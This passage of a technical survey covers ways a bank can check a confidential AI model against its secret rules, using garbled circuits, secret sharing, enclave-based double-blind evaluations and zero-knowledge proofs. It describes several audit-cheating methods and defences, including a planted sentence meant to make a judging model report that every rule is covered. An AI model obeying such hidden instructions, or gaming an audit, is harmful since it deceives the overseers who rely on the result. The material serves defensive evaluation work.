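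Another approach is to write the rule as a formula and give it to a public program as secret input. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (Koll, Rosulek and Abbas, 2026) does this for rules about measurements over time, such as an aircraft's altitude. The program has to compute every operation the formula might contain and then secretly select the right one, since skipping any would reveal part of the rule. For recordings of 250 measurements, the main computation took between 0.13 and 1.6 seconds, depending on the kinds of formula allowed. Setup took up to 9 more seconds, and the two computers had to prepare about 4 gigabytes of random data beforehand.

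Their program shows both sides how far the measurements are from breaking the rule, a margin that engineers use to search for faults. Sharing this margin would be a mistake for R1 because it could reveal each side's secret to the other. If the provider's rate were 0.48% and the bank's limit 0.50%, both would see a margin of 0.02 percentage points. The bank could subtract it from its limit to get the provider's confidential rate, and a provider that guessed the kind of rule could add it to its rate to get the bank's secret limit. The program would need a further step that reduced the margin to pass or fail and showed the result only to the bank.

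Hiding the function also creates a risk for the provider, which can no longer tell what kind of question it is answering. The bank might ask about a category unrelated to its app, or whether a certain figure is an odd number. A fixed form with blanks for the categories and limits at least restricts the bank to questions about limits, and may be the better compromise for a rule this simple.

### Making the provider enter the true figures

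The bank never sees the table, so the provider could enter zero for all 40 rates and pass every check. The usual definitions of security do not cover false inputs like these, even the strict definitions that account for cheating. *Enforcing Input Correctness via Certification in Garbled Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Blanton and Bayatbabolghani, 2017) describes this as the largest limitation of those definitions.

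The auditor's signature helps only if the computation itself checks it. Otherwise, the provider could show the bank a genuine signed hash of the table and then enter different figures into the protocol. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) applies the same reasoning to approved model weights. In that design, the program that loads the weights has to hash the exact bytes it passes on, because a hash declared by the machine's operator is not enough.

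Zhang, Blanton and Bayatbabolghani estimate that checking an RSA signature, a common type, inside the circuit would take over 40 million gates, even with a short 1,024-bit key. The circuit can be much smaller if the auditor signs a salted hash of the table and the bank checks that signature in the ordinary way, outside the circuit. The circuit then recomputes the hash from the figures the provider enters, compares it with the signed one, and outputs "pass" only if the two match and both limits are met. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, this adds about 45,000 AND gates, 40 times as many as the comparison with the limits needs, but a laptop can garble them in a fraction of a second. The auditor should sign the model version and expiry date along with the hash, because otherwise the provider could enter an older table with better figures.

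*Secure Storage and Privacy-Preserving Scanpath Comparison via Garbled Circuits in Eye Tracking* (2026) applies a similar sequence of steps to recordings of where people look. The garbled circuit checks that nobody has altered the stored data, decrypts them and compares the two recordings, without revealing any intermediate results.

Zhang, Blanton and Bayatbabolghani propose instead that the auditor prepare the certificate in a form that fits the garbling. The bank then has to verify only one ordinary signature and do some hashing. But the auditor has to do extra work for every future use, so it would need to decide in advance how many checks the table will serve.

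The provider could also garble the wrong circuit, for example one that always outputs "pass". The standard defence is cut-and-choose. The provider garbles 100 copies of the circuit, the bank picks 50 at random, and the provider opens those for inspection. The bank evaluates the other 50 and takes the majority verdict. To change that verdict, the provider would need at least 26 bad copies, all among the 50 unopened ones. The chance that all 26 escape inspection is less than one in a billion.

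In a subtler attack, the provider learns one of the bank's secret bits from whether the bank complains. The provider spoils one label in an oblivious transfer, for example the label for 0. The computation then fails only if the bank's bit is 0, so a complaint reveals the bit. To prevent this, the bank can replace each secret bit with many random bits that give its value only when combined, so that a single spoiled label reveals nothing about the secret bit.

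These defences make the protocol slower and more complicated. The systems by Henzinger and colleagues and by Koll and colleagues do not include them and assume that the parties follow the protocol. Henzinger and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a cheater has some chance of being caught in each round, so detection becomes almost certain over many rounds. In *Honorific Security*, an outside arbiter does the checking afterwards and can identify the cheater, which made the protocol up to 13 times as fast as one with full protection. This approach may suit the bank and the provider well because they already have an auditor, who could be the arbiter, and a contract, which could set the penalty.

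### Splitting the check among several computers

Garbling is slow for large rules because the provider has to encrypt every gate again in each round. In *Distributed Privacy-Preserving Monitoring* (Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues, 2026), several computers share the monitoring, and none of them sees the data.

Suppose the secret rate is 48. The provider picks two random numbers between 0 and 255, say 201 and 77, and then a third, 26, so that their sum, 304, leaves a remainder of 48 when divided by 256. Each of three computers gets one of these numbers and can't learn the rate from it alone. To add two secret rates, each computer adds the numbers it holds. To multiply or compare rates, the computers have to exchange messages, but they never reconstruct the rates. They combine their numbers only to get the final one-bit result.

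With three computers, every test took less than 0.7 seconds per step except a rule about 1,000 software locks, which took 1.27 seconds. Garbled circuits had taken at least 18 seconds for comparable rules.

The speed depends on the computers not pooling their pieces, and Karimi and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how many have to be honest. They require one honest computer in the abstract and the privacy theorems, but a majority in the introduction, which would be two out of three. In the discussion, they treat these as the same condition.

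The number of computers that must be honest to protect the secret depends on how the provider splits it. In the example with 201, 77 and 26, any two computers that pooled their numbers would still learn nothing about the rate, so one honest computer is enough. But the prototype that produced the timings used Shamir's secret sharing, in which the provider draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret value and gives each computer one point on the line. Two points determine a line, so any two computers could recover the secret, and at least two of the three must be honest.

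Hiding each secret with a parabola instead of a line would stop two computers from recovering it, because it takes three points to determine a parabola. But the computers multiply secrets by multiplying their points. Multiplying two lines gives a parabola, which three computers have enough points to determine, while multiplying two parabolas gives a curve that takes five. The measured speeds therefore apply only when a majority of the computers are honest.

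The bank could not run two of the three computers itself, since it could then read the provider's table. It would have to bring in outsiders, who would learn the rule because every monitoring computer in this design knows it. The bank could probably keep its limits secret by splitting them into pieces too, because the system already stores its running totals that way. False figures also remain a problem. *Improved Signature Schemes for Secure Multi-Party Computation with Certified Inputs* (Blanton and Jeong, 2018) adapts two existing signature schemes so that computers working on split data can check that the inputs are the certified ones.

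### Checking certificates with published keys

All these protocols need both sides to take part in each check. *Evidential Transactions with Cyberlogic* (Ruess and Shankar, 2023) proposes a way for anyone to check a certificate against a private policy without contacting the policy's owner. In this system, certificates are signed logical statements. A consulate, for example, collects signed statements from a traveller's bank and insurer before it issues a visa, and a border guard can verify the result. Anyone who checks the whole chain of evidence normally has to read every policy involved.

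One proposal is to hide the policy with functional encryption, in which the private key gives only the result of some calculation on the message, rather than the message itself. The policy's owner would turn its checking program into a pair of keys and publish both. Anyone could then encrypt a certificate with one key, decrypt it with the other, and get "ok" or "not ok".

The bank could publish such keys once, and any provider could find out whether its certificate was good enough. But a provider could also discover the limit in R1 by inventing certificates with rates of 0.3%, 0.4% and so on until the answer changed. The bank could reduce this risk by having the program reject any certificate without an auditor's signature.

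Ruess and Shankar recognise that someone could learn a policy by watching the answers. They also concede that publishing both keys is unusual and that the policy might be reconstructed from them. They therefore outline a variant that encrypts the policy and the certificate separately and provides a token that computes only the verdict. They propose both versions but do not report building either.

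### Comparing two secret rules

A provider may want to keep the wording of a promise confidential as well as its test results. The bank then has to check whether the secret promise covers its own secret rule, meaning that there is no situation in which the promise is kept but the rule is broken. If both are logical formulas, this becomes a satisfiability (SAT) problem, which asks whether any combination of true and false values makes a formula true.

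Suppose the provider has promised in confidence that its refund agent never refunds more than the original charge, while the bank's rule forbids refunds over $500 without approval. An unapproved $600 refund on a $600 charge keeps the promise but breaks the rule, so the promise does not guarantee that the agent will follow the rule.

*ppSAT* (Luo, Judson and colleagues, 2022) presents a solver that lets two parties run this kind of search without showing each other their formulas. An ordinary solver guesses a value for one variable, simplifies the formula and continues, and it is fast because it adapts its guesses to the formula. A private solver has to hide its guesses, so it loses much of that advantage. According to *Towards Practical Privacy-Preserving SAT Solving* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ppSAT fails on formulas of practical size because it supports only the most basic algorithm.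 The 2026 paper presents a solver meant to bring the method closer to practical use.

*IVeri* (2022) applied private SAT solving to agreements between internet networks, and *BlindMarket* (2026) applied it to confidential hardware designs. It could work for the bank's rules about an agent's actions, such as refunds, but not for rules about what a chatbot says, because nobody can write those as formulas.

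Private model checking has a similar limitation. It tests whether every possible run of a system obeys a rule. Henzinger and colleagues warn that such methods scale badly to systems with an enormous number of states, and they monitor outputs for that reason. A language model can have far too many possible conversations for anyone to check them all.

### Tests on AI evidence

The published tests of the hidden-rule monitors did not use evidence about AI models. Henzinger and colleagues used office doors, software locks and blood sugar readings, and Karimi and colleagues added a car that has to stay within a certain area. Koll and colleagues mention attack testing of machine learning models by outsiders as a growing use for this kind of protocol, but their own tests used altitude recordings and simulated vehicles, including an F-16.

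Tests that kept both an AI model and its questions secret have relied on enclaves. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. They used the old model GPT-2 and a set of biology questions as public stand-ins for the secrets. The run took under two hours. Anthropic could read the evaluation code, so the setup would have hidden the questions but not the institute's testing method. Besides the MLCommons prompts, Trask and colleagues ran a private set about harmful content in Singapore on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in partnership with that country's AI safety institute.

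The bank's comparison of two rates needs a smaller circuit than most of the published tests, so computing power is unlikely to be an obstacle. The harder part would probably be getting an auditor to test the model in 40 categories and sign the results in a form that a circuit can check.

### Why an AI judge does not fit

The comparison takes little computation because somebody has already judged the responses and counted the violations. The provider has no such counts for R2 and R3, and no simple formula can tell a harmless reply from a hint that an account is under review, so the computation would have to include a language model as the judge.

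A fairly small judge with 8 billion weights does roughly one multiplication per weight for each token it reads, and multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes about 64 AND gates. Reading a single token would therefore take about 500 billion AND gates, 5 million times the size that Henzinger and colleagues found feasible. At 32 bytes per garbled AND gate, the provider would have to send the bank about 16 terabytes for every token.

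Splitting the work among several computers makes multiplication much more efficient, but the largest test by Karimi and colleagues used about 820,000 prepared multiplications per step, and the judge would need about 10,000 times as many for one token. Specialised protocols use graphics chips to speed up this arithmetic. In *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, matrix multiplication, which is most of what a language model does, still accounts for most of the overhead of protecting against cheaters. That design also depends on trusted hardware modules that have access to all the inputs.

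The bank could keep the judge out of the circuit by asking the auditor to run it and sign the counts, but the auditor would then have to read R2 and R3. Alternatively, the bank could run the judge in an enclave with the model and the secret questions, which would mean trusting the hardware instead of the cryptography.

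## Running secret tests on a secret model inside an enclave

No provider has a confidential table that shows whether its model follows R2, the bank's rule against telling customers that their account is under fraud review. Someone has to ask the model new questions and judge the replies. With an enclave, the bank can do this without showing the provider its questions, and the provider doesn't have to hand over the model's weights.

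### A test for R2

Each test question needs an invented account record as well as a customer's message, because a model cannot reveal that an account is under review unless it has that information. The record might show that the bank has been reviewing the account since Tuesday, and the customer might ask why a payment to a builder has not arrived.

Suppose the bank draws 600 such questions at random from a pool that resembles its traffic, and the model passes all of them. By the formula for clean runs, the violation rate is then at most about 0.5%, with 95% confidence. That cannot establish R2, which allows no failures, but the test can still catch models that break R2 often. A model that broke it in 1% of these conversations would have a 99.8% chance of failing at least once. A model that broke it in 0.1% of them would pass 55% of the time, or 5% of the time if the bank asked 3,000 questions.

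Some leaks appear only when customers compare their replies, so judging replies one at a time would miss them. To catch these leaks, the bank can ask each question twice, once with a review in the account record and once without, and have the judge compare the two replies. Each pair counts as one test. If the bank arranged its 600 questions as 300 pairs, a clean run would give a limit of about 1%. Getting back to 0.5% would take 600 pairs, or 1,200 replies.

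Experienced staff need a long time to write hundreds of realistic questions about fraud reviews. The bank will want to reuse them on the next version of the model, but they are only worth reusing if the provider has not seen them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing ways of testing proprietary models protected the testers' secrets particularly poorly.

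### The procedure

Trask and colleagues call their procedure double-blind evaluation, because the tester cannot see the model and the model's owner cannot see the test. For the bank, it would go like this:

1. The two sides agree on the software the enclave will run, the result it will release and who will receive it.
2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave from a cloud company and starts the software. This gives that side only one extra power, which is to switch the machine off.
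3. Both ask the enclave for an attestation and check that the signed hash matches the agreed software.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, the provider uploads a dummy model and the bank uploads dummy questions, so that each can try out its code.
5. The provider encrypts its weights and inference code and sends them to the enclave. The bank does the same with its questions and any code for judging the replies.
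6. Each side reads the other's code, apart from any parts the owner has blacked out, and approves it. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
7. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to the agreed recipient, deletes everything and shuts down.

The check in step 3 has to cover the operating system as well as the test program, because if the system allowed remote logins, an administrator could change the program after the bank had checked it. The enclave therefore runs a modified system with remote login, keyboard and screen disabled. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* adds that debugging tools do not work inside an enclave, so nobody can use them to watch or alter the program. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before starting it, and the chip signs the chain of hashes.

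The enclave also creates a new pair of keys when it starts and includes the public key in the signed report. The bank uses that key to set up the encrypted connection for its questions. Otherwise, an impostor could forward a genuine enclave's report and collect the questions itself. The bank also sends a random number that must appear in the report, so nobody can reuse an old report.

The two sides also need to confirm that the signed hash is of a program built from the source code they have read. They can do this if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source code gets the same program, bit for bit. One person can then expose a swapped version by rebuilding the software and getting a different hash.

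### Code that one side wants to hide

The millionaires who compared their fortunes in an enclave could both read the whole program first. The bank and the provider may not want to show each other their code, since the provider's inference code can contain trade secrets and the bank's judging code could reveal R2. But neither wants to give its secrets to a program it cannot read, because that program might leak them.

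Trask and colleagues' solution works because secret programs consist of ordinary steps. A secret AI model, for example, still consists largely of adding and multiplying big grids of numbers with public software libraries. The provider can therefore black out parts of its code, and a tool called syft-restrict confirms that those parts use only functions on an approved list. The list might include the function that adds two grids of numbers but exclude functions that open a network connection or save data where somebody could collect it later. The bank can black out parts of its judging code under a similar restriction.

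In *Confidential Attestation* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2020), the enclave first loads a small public program that checks the secret code. The code's owner has to compile it with extra safety instructions, for example before every operation that writes to memory, and the checking program rejects the code if any of these are missing. The checking program needs only about 2,000 lines because the owner's compiler does most of the processing beforehand. The safety instructions slowed programs such as credit scoring by about 20% on average. The prototype used an early type of enclave with about 96 MB of usable memory, far too little for a language model.

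Both methods restrict where the data can go, but the provider could still load a more cautious model than the one it sells. The prototype in *Attestable Audits* deals with part of this problem. Its enclave hashes the weights, the test code and the questions, and signs these hashes together with the result. The bank could compare the hash of the weights with the one in the provider's certificate, but it would still need evidence that the model serving the bank's customers uses the same weights.

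### Google's test with real secrets

Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind test of a proprietary model on 27 August 2026 in the post *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Trask and colleagues describe the test in the technical report. AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI systems, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from a reserve that MLCommons had never run through any model. The people who wrote the prompts had signed non-disclosure agreements.

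AVERI encrypted the prompts and sent them to an enclave in Google's cloud, which ran the model on one Nvidia H100 GPU. AVERI then decrypted the responses, and its own staff judged them. Singapore's AI safety institute later ran its own prompts on the same model. Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses in either test, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined makes PySyft, the software that managed the exchange.

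The bank could judge the replies the way AVERI did. If the enclave sends them only to the bank, the bank's fraud staff can read all 600 without relying on an AI judge for R2. The provider probably wouldn't object, since a customer sees the model's replies anyway.

The report gives neither the scores nor the number of prompts, so it is evidence that two organisations can run such a test, but it doesn't show how well Gemini behaved.

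The run also fell short of the procedure in several ways, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge. Gemini depends on some of Google's own software, and rewriting Gemini to use only public libraries would have been too much work for the project. So AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all the code and that the approved list did not cover all of it. The operating system's source code is public, but outsiders cannot reproduce the exact build because it requires Google's private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

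Because of these gaps, AVERI had to trust Google a good deal. The main argument for enclaves is that the cloud operator would have to collude with the chip maker to read the data. In this run, the cloud operator also owned the model, wrote the code that AVERI could not inspect, and checked the attestation. A bank worried about the provider seeing its questions should ask for a cloud company that does not belong to the provider and an attestation that the bank can verify without the provider's services.

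Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review had replaced computing as the main bottleneck. They want software to handle the checks automatically, so that users need only look for something like the padlock icon in a web browser.

### Earlier trials with public data

Earlier trials had used public models and questions as stand-ins for secrets:

| Trial | Model | Questions | Enclave | Real secrets |
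|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TRUCE*, 2024 | Llama 2 7B and others | Public test sets | Nvidia H100 | None |
| OpenMined pilot, 2024 | GPT-2 | Five rows from a public biology set | Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud | None |
| *Attestable Audits*, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, compressed | Three public test sets | Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, without a GPU | None |
| Trask and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Unpublished prompts | Nvidia H100 in Google's cloud | Weights and prompts |

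OpenMined's pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute mainly tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation. All the participants joined a call to write, review and approve the test. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that this took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds to transfer the files, run the model and return the results. That is impressively fast, but the pilot used a handful of public questions and a small public model whose design everyone could see. A bank and a provider with secrets to protect would probably need weeks of legal work before the call.

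The pilot had one advantage over Google's later test. Neither the tester nor the model's owner controlled the machine, because the enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud and services run by Microsoft and Nvidia checked the attestation.

The prototype in *Attestable Audits* focuses more on proving the result to outsiders. Its enclave runs the model and test code in a sandbox, a closed-off area inside the enclave, so that malicious code cannot interfere with the hashes or the signature. It releases one combined score and publishes the signed result in a public log. The bank could use the same method but keep the log private, since it has no reason to announce that it tests for fraud-review leaks.

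Memory limits forced the researchers to compress the model's weights to 4 bits each. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test. The uncompressed model scored 58.9%, but it ran on a GPU without an enclave and had room for longer texts. The rate of toxic replies was nearly the same, at 2.4% for the compressed model and 2.6% for the uncompressed one. Compression might change R2's behaviour more, so a bank should test the version its customers will use.

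### Speed and cost

An enclave adds little to the running time when the model runs on a GPU. In *TRUCE*, Llama 2 7B took 0.0530 seconds per passage without an enclave and 0.0535 seconds with one, an increase of about 1%. Without a GPU, the test is much slower. Suppose the model's 600 replies to the bank average 150 tokens, or 90,000 tokens total. At the speeds and prices in *Attestable Audits*, a small model on a GPU without an enclave would generate them in about seven and a half minutes for 11 cents. Generating them in an enclave without a GPU would take nearly 14 hours and cost about $5.20.

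Most of that difference comes from the missing GPU. On the same number of processor cores, the enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. The paper's headline figure, 21.7 times the cost of using a GPU, is for a processor without an enclave. With the enclave, the paper's prices give a ratio of about 48.

Larger models have to run on several GPUs at once. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe tests by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights and ran on eight Nvidia H200 chips. The enclave added 6.7% to the running time for plain text generation, in line with the 5–7% that McCann-Sayles and Verma consider normal. It added 33.4% when software was recording what happened inside the model. For a second model, the increases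 were 11.1% and 38.3%.

The extra delay arises between the processor and the GPU. The GPU calculates at nearly full speed in an enclave, but the machine has to encrypt everything that passes between the two chips. Normally, the software saves the hundreds of instructions needed for one token and replays them with a single command, so little data has to pass between the chips. The recording tool has to stop at each layer of the model, so the processor has to send the instructions one at a time, and each transfer adds delay.

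The recording tool is slow even without an enclave. For the second model, the time rose from 0.445 seconds in the normal mode to 1.567 seconds with the tool attached, and to 2.168 seconds with the enclave added. The bank only needs the text of the replies for R2, so the lower overhead of the normal mode applies. An auditor might accept the slower method to look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test.

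McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells enclave computing, so independent measurements would be welcome, but there may be few. In June 2026 Tinfoil (2026) looked for public measurements on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and found none. For the previous generation, it found work on single GPUs and only one paper on several GPUs, and that paper used emulated drivers. Phala, another enclave computing company, measured a 34-fold slowdown when loading a model into a confidential GPU. At that rate a 30-second load would take 17 minutes, but the enclave has to load the weights only once per test.

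Doing the same with encryption alone is still far too slow for most uses. *TRUCE* also ran Llama 2 7B with two-party computation, and each passage took 12.3 seconds, about 230 times as long as without protection. The two machines exchanged about 199,000 GB of data for 5,153 passages, or 39 GB per passage. That is far less than the garbled circuits in the bank's earlier example would need, but the protocol assumed that both sides would follow the rules and knew the model's architecture. The model also had to give only the last word of each passage.

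*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, September 2026) cites reported times of hundreds of seconds per token for running language models with encryption alone. At 100 seconds per token, the bank would wait more than four hours for a 150-token reply. The 600-question test would take 104 days if the model answered the questions one after another.

### Whom both sides still have to trust

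Neither side has to trust the other completely, but both have to trust the companies that make the processor (Intel or AMD) and the GPU (Nvidia). Each company vouches for its chips with its own secret keys, and anyone who stole those keys could sign a false attestation for a machine that has no protections. The lowest layers of the processor's software are also closed, so outsiders cannot rebuild them. Trask and colleagues consider the risk from this closed software unavoidable but limited. Every user of the chip gets the same software, which makes it hard to target one victim, and the attestation shows its version, so the bank can refuse an outdated one.

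A flaw in the software above those layers, such as the operating system or PySyft, could also let data out, even if the chip worked perfectly and every hash matched. This is why the code review takes so long.

The cloud operator physically controls the machine, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves from that position. Some attacks infer secrets from side effects, such as timing or patterns in memory use. Others disturb the chip while it runs, or give it false information about its memory layout. Some attacks need no help from the chip maker, so it is somewhat optimistic to argue that the operator and the manufacturer would have to collude. Manufacturers fix many of the flaws, and users can then reject any enclave whose attestation shows the old software, but a fix cannot recover questions or weights that have already leaked.

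Spreading a model over many GPUs creates further risks. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between the chips could reveal how a model works. Phala reports that attestation does not yet fully cover the connections between GPUs on Nvidia's newer hardware.

The bank and the provider could run the test twice, on enclaves from different manufacturers, so that a forger would have to break both to fake the result. But *Attestable Audits* points out that this makes the secrets less safe, because a flaw in either enclave is enough to expose them. The provider has more to lose, since its weights may be worth billions of dollars, while the bank can write new questions. The provider may therefore insist on running the test only on its own machines, though the bank should like that arrangement least.

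### Letting a model compare two confidential texts

An enclave can also run a language model that reads both sides' documents. Suppose the provider has confidential guidelines on how its model should handle questions about accounts, and the bank wants to know whether they cover R2. The private solvers for logical formulas cannot check this because both texts are in ordinary English. A language model could read both and report only whether the guidelines cover R2.

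Duddu and He give the example of two banks that want to know which kinds of fraud appear on both their lists of suspicious accounts, without revealing the lists. One list describes customers who make deposits just under $10,000, and the other describes people who split deposits to stay below a threshold. A language model can recognise both as structuring, whereas a program that looks for identical entries would find no match. Duddu and He credit the idea of using a model for this to an earlier paper by Shumailov and colleagues, which did not work out how to build it.

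A model in an enclave can still reveal secrets in its answers, for example if one side asks it to quote the other's document. Duddu and He train their model to resist such requests and add a program that checks each answer and rewrites any that paraphrase confidential details. In their tests on three applications, very little leaked, and the model's performance on other tasks fell by less than 6 percentage points. They did not try to defend against attacks on the enclave itself.

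*Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a blog post with a working prototype, suggests a simpler restriction. Both sides sign a plan that specifies the documents, the exact instructions to the model and the form of the answer. Ordinary code then reduces the output to one bit, so at most one bit can leave the enclave per run, whatever the model does. Both sides must be able to download and inspect the model.

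That openness makes it easier for the provider to cheat. It could hide a sentence in its guidelines telling the model to report that every rule is covered, and test the wording on its own copy of the model until it worked. The post suggests that the enclave pick one of several models at random, so that the trick has to work on all of them. Each side could also add its own secret filter for such sentences, provided the filter can only read the text and return a very short answer.

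The post also proposes an appeal for a side that believes the model has wrongly flagged it. That side could correct the text that caused the error or ask a second question to clear up the misunderstanding, and either step would run inside the enclave under signed instructions. Appeals would work less well for the bank and the provider. A provider that does not know R2 would struggle to work out what the model had objected to. If the model wrongly reported that the guidelines cover R2, the provider would have no reason to appeal, and the bank could not notice the error. The post therefore recommends a model that errs towards raising objections.

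The prototype runs from start to finish in a real enclave, but it is only a demonstration. Anyone can sign in as both parties and read their data, and no attacker has seriously tried to break it. The judge may also be inaccurate, since models in other tests often misapplied exceptions when comparing conversations with a written policy.

The comparison would be most useful to the bank for deciding how much testing to do. If it indicates that the guidelines do not cover R2, the bank can go ahead with its 600 secret questions or choose another provider. If it indicates that they do, the bank should still ask some of the questions, because the guidelines describe how the provider wants its model to behave, and the model may not always follow them.

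## Zero-knowledge proofs about a hidden model

An enclave test is only as reliable as the chip and the companies that vouch for it. A zero-knowledge proof would let the bank rely on mathematics instead. The provider would run the model on its own machines using the bank's questions, then prove that its weights produced the result without revealing them. The drawback for the bank is that the provider would see the questions.

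### What the provider proves

For R1, the limit on personal data, the test could go like this:

1. The provider sends the bank a commitment to its weights.
2. The bank draws 3,000 questions at random from its own traffic and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider runs the model and returns the replies.
4. The provider proves that the committed weights produced exactly these replies.
5. The bank checks the proof and judges the replies.

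The statement in step 4 has a public part, which both sides know, and a private part, which only the provider knows:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Public | The commitment c, the questions S and the replies Y |
| Private | The weights M and the random string ρ that hides them in the commitment |

The provider proves that it knows an M and a ρ for which

c = Commit(M, ρ) and M(S) = Y

The condition on c stops the provider from switching models after it has read the questions. The condition on Y means that this model gives these replies to these questions.

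*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) replaces M(S) = Y with the more general form f(M, S) = 1, where f is a pass rule such as "at most 8 of the 3,000 replies disclose personal data". This lets the provider keep the replies secret too. But f is public, so the provider would learn the bank's limit and the judge's instructions. If the judge were a language model, the proof would also have to cover the judge's computation. M(S) = Y suits the bank better because it includes the replies, which the bank can then judge in private.

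If the model's output is partly random, the provider could run it several times and prove only the best run. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) prevents this by deriving the random choices from a number that the client supplies.

### How the proof works

Most of the work of running a language model is multiplying large grids of numbers. To get one entry of the result, the computer multiplies each number in a row by the matching number in a column and adds the products. Suppose the row is (1, 2), the column is (3, 4), and the provider claims the answer is 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. The sumcheck protocol lets the bank test this claim without redoing the sum.

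The provider draws a straight line through each pair of numbers. The line for the row is 1 + x, which equals 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1. The line for the column is 3 + x. Their product is x² + 4x + 3, and the provider sends this curve to the bank. The bank checks that the curve's values at 0 and 1, which are 3 and 8, add up to 11. It then picks a random number, say 5, where the curve equals 48. The provider has to show that the two lines equal 6 and 8 at that point, which is consistent with the curve because 6 × 8 = 48.

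If the provider had claimed 12, it would have needed a different curve, such as x² + 5x + 3. That curve equals 53 at x = 5, so the check would fail. Two different curves of this kind meet at two points at most, and the bank picks its number from such a large range that it would almost certainly pick neither. For longer rows, the provider and the bank repeat the step. Each round halves the length of the sum, so a row of 4,096 numbers takes 12 rounds.

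Some steps in a language model are not sums of products, so the provider proves that each of their input-output pairs appears in a public table of correct pairs (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*). The proof then works backwards through the model, from the result to the questions, and uses the commitment to check each claim about the weights.

The row's value at x = 5 reveals a little about the weights, and the bank could combine many such values to work them out. A zero-knowledge proof therefore masks these values with random numbers. Solberg's system omits the masks and is meant for models with public weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 unmasked proofs would reveal a provider's secret weights.

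### Why the provider sees the test

The provider has to know the questions because it runs the model on them. The bank could put the questions in the private part of the proof and only a commitment to them in the public part. Outsiders could then check the proof without reading the questions, but the provider would still see them, because whoever makes a proof has to know its private part. A zero-knowledge proof made by the provider can therefore protect the provider's secrets, but it can't hide the deployer's questions from the provider. The roles reverse only when the deployer makes the proof, for example to show a business partner that it applied its hidden fraud rules.

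Even the provider's protection is incomplete. The proof system in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) hides the weights and all intermediate values, but the bank needs to know the model's architecture to check the proof. Developers of proprietary models often keep the architecture secret too.

The same asymmetry appears in proofs about ordinary software. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) presents a way for a company to prove that a secret program obeys a public rule in every possible run. If the rule is that no customer waits forever for an answer, the company gives each state of the program a number that falls at every step of a wait. The number cannot drop below zero, so every wait must end. The company publishes the rule and the numbers, then proves in zero knowledge that every step of the secret program conforms to them.

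The numbers can reveal something about the program, such as the longest possible wait. Berrang and colleagues warn that in extreme cases the rule and the numbers could determine the whole program, and they leave the choice of a safe rule to the user. Their prototype handled programs with about 4,000 states in two hours, or about two million when the program had only simple linear steps. A chatbot has far more possible conversations than that, but the method might suit a small piece of software around it, such as the part that approves refunds. The bank could not use it for R3, because the company would need to read the rule.

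The bank can keep its questions secret until the provider has committed to its weights. Once revealed, the questions can't be reused, because the provider could train its next model on them. The bank therefore needs new questions for every version and for every retry after a failure. For R2, the rule about fraud reviews, 600 pairs of questions for each of four versions a year would come to 2,400 pairs. With an enclave, the bank could keep using the same 600 pairs.

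### Commit first, then test

The provider must commit to its model before seeing the test data. Luck and colleagues showed that a provider who sees the data first can pass an accuracy test at over 99% with a model that scores under 30% on fresh data from the same source. The proof is valid, but it covers only those test questions, and the auditor wants to know how the model will behave on others.

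Luck and colleagues therefore define security in terms of the whole population of questions. An honest provider whose model meets the rule should almost always pass, and the audit should reveal nothing else about the model. No provider should be able to change the model after committing to it. A model that breaks a slightly looser version of the rule should almost always fail, whatever its provider does. The looser version is necessary because a finite test cannot distinguish a violation rate of 0.50% from one of 0.51%.

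A simple procedure provably meets this definition. The provider commits to the model, the auditor then draws fresh questions at random, and the provider proves the result in zero knowledge. Because the model was fixed before the auditor drew the questions, the questions are an ordinary random sample and the usual statistics apply. The chance that a bad model passes is at most the chance of a lucky sample plus the tiny chance that the provider can fake a proof.

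They work this out for accuracy. Let t be the highest acceptable error rate and δ a small margin. The model passes if its error rate on n questions is at most t + δ. A model with a true rate of t or less then almost always passes, and a pass shows that the true rate is at most t + 2δ. The chance of a mistake in either direction is at most

2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 questions and a margin of 2 percentage points, this is less than 0.1%. Getting the same bound with a margin of 1 point takes 40,000 questions.

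This formula requires far more questions than necessary when violations are rare. The bank would need about 3.8 million to check R1's limit of 0.5% with a margin of 0.1 percentage points. But the procedure works with any pass rule whose error rates are known, so the bank can instead calculate the exact probability that a model passes. Suppose a model passes if at most 4 of 3,000 replies disclose personal data. A model with a true disclosure rate of 0.5% would then pass less than 0.1% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.05% would pass about 98% of the time.

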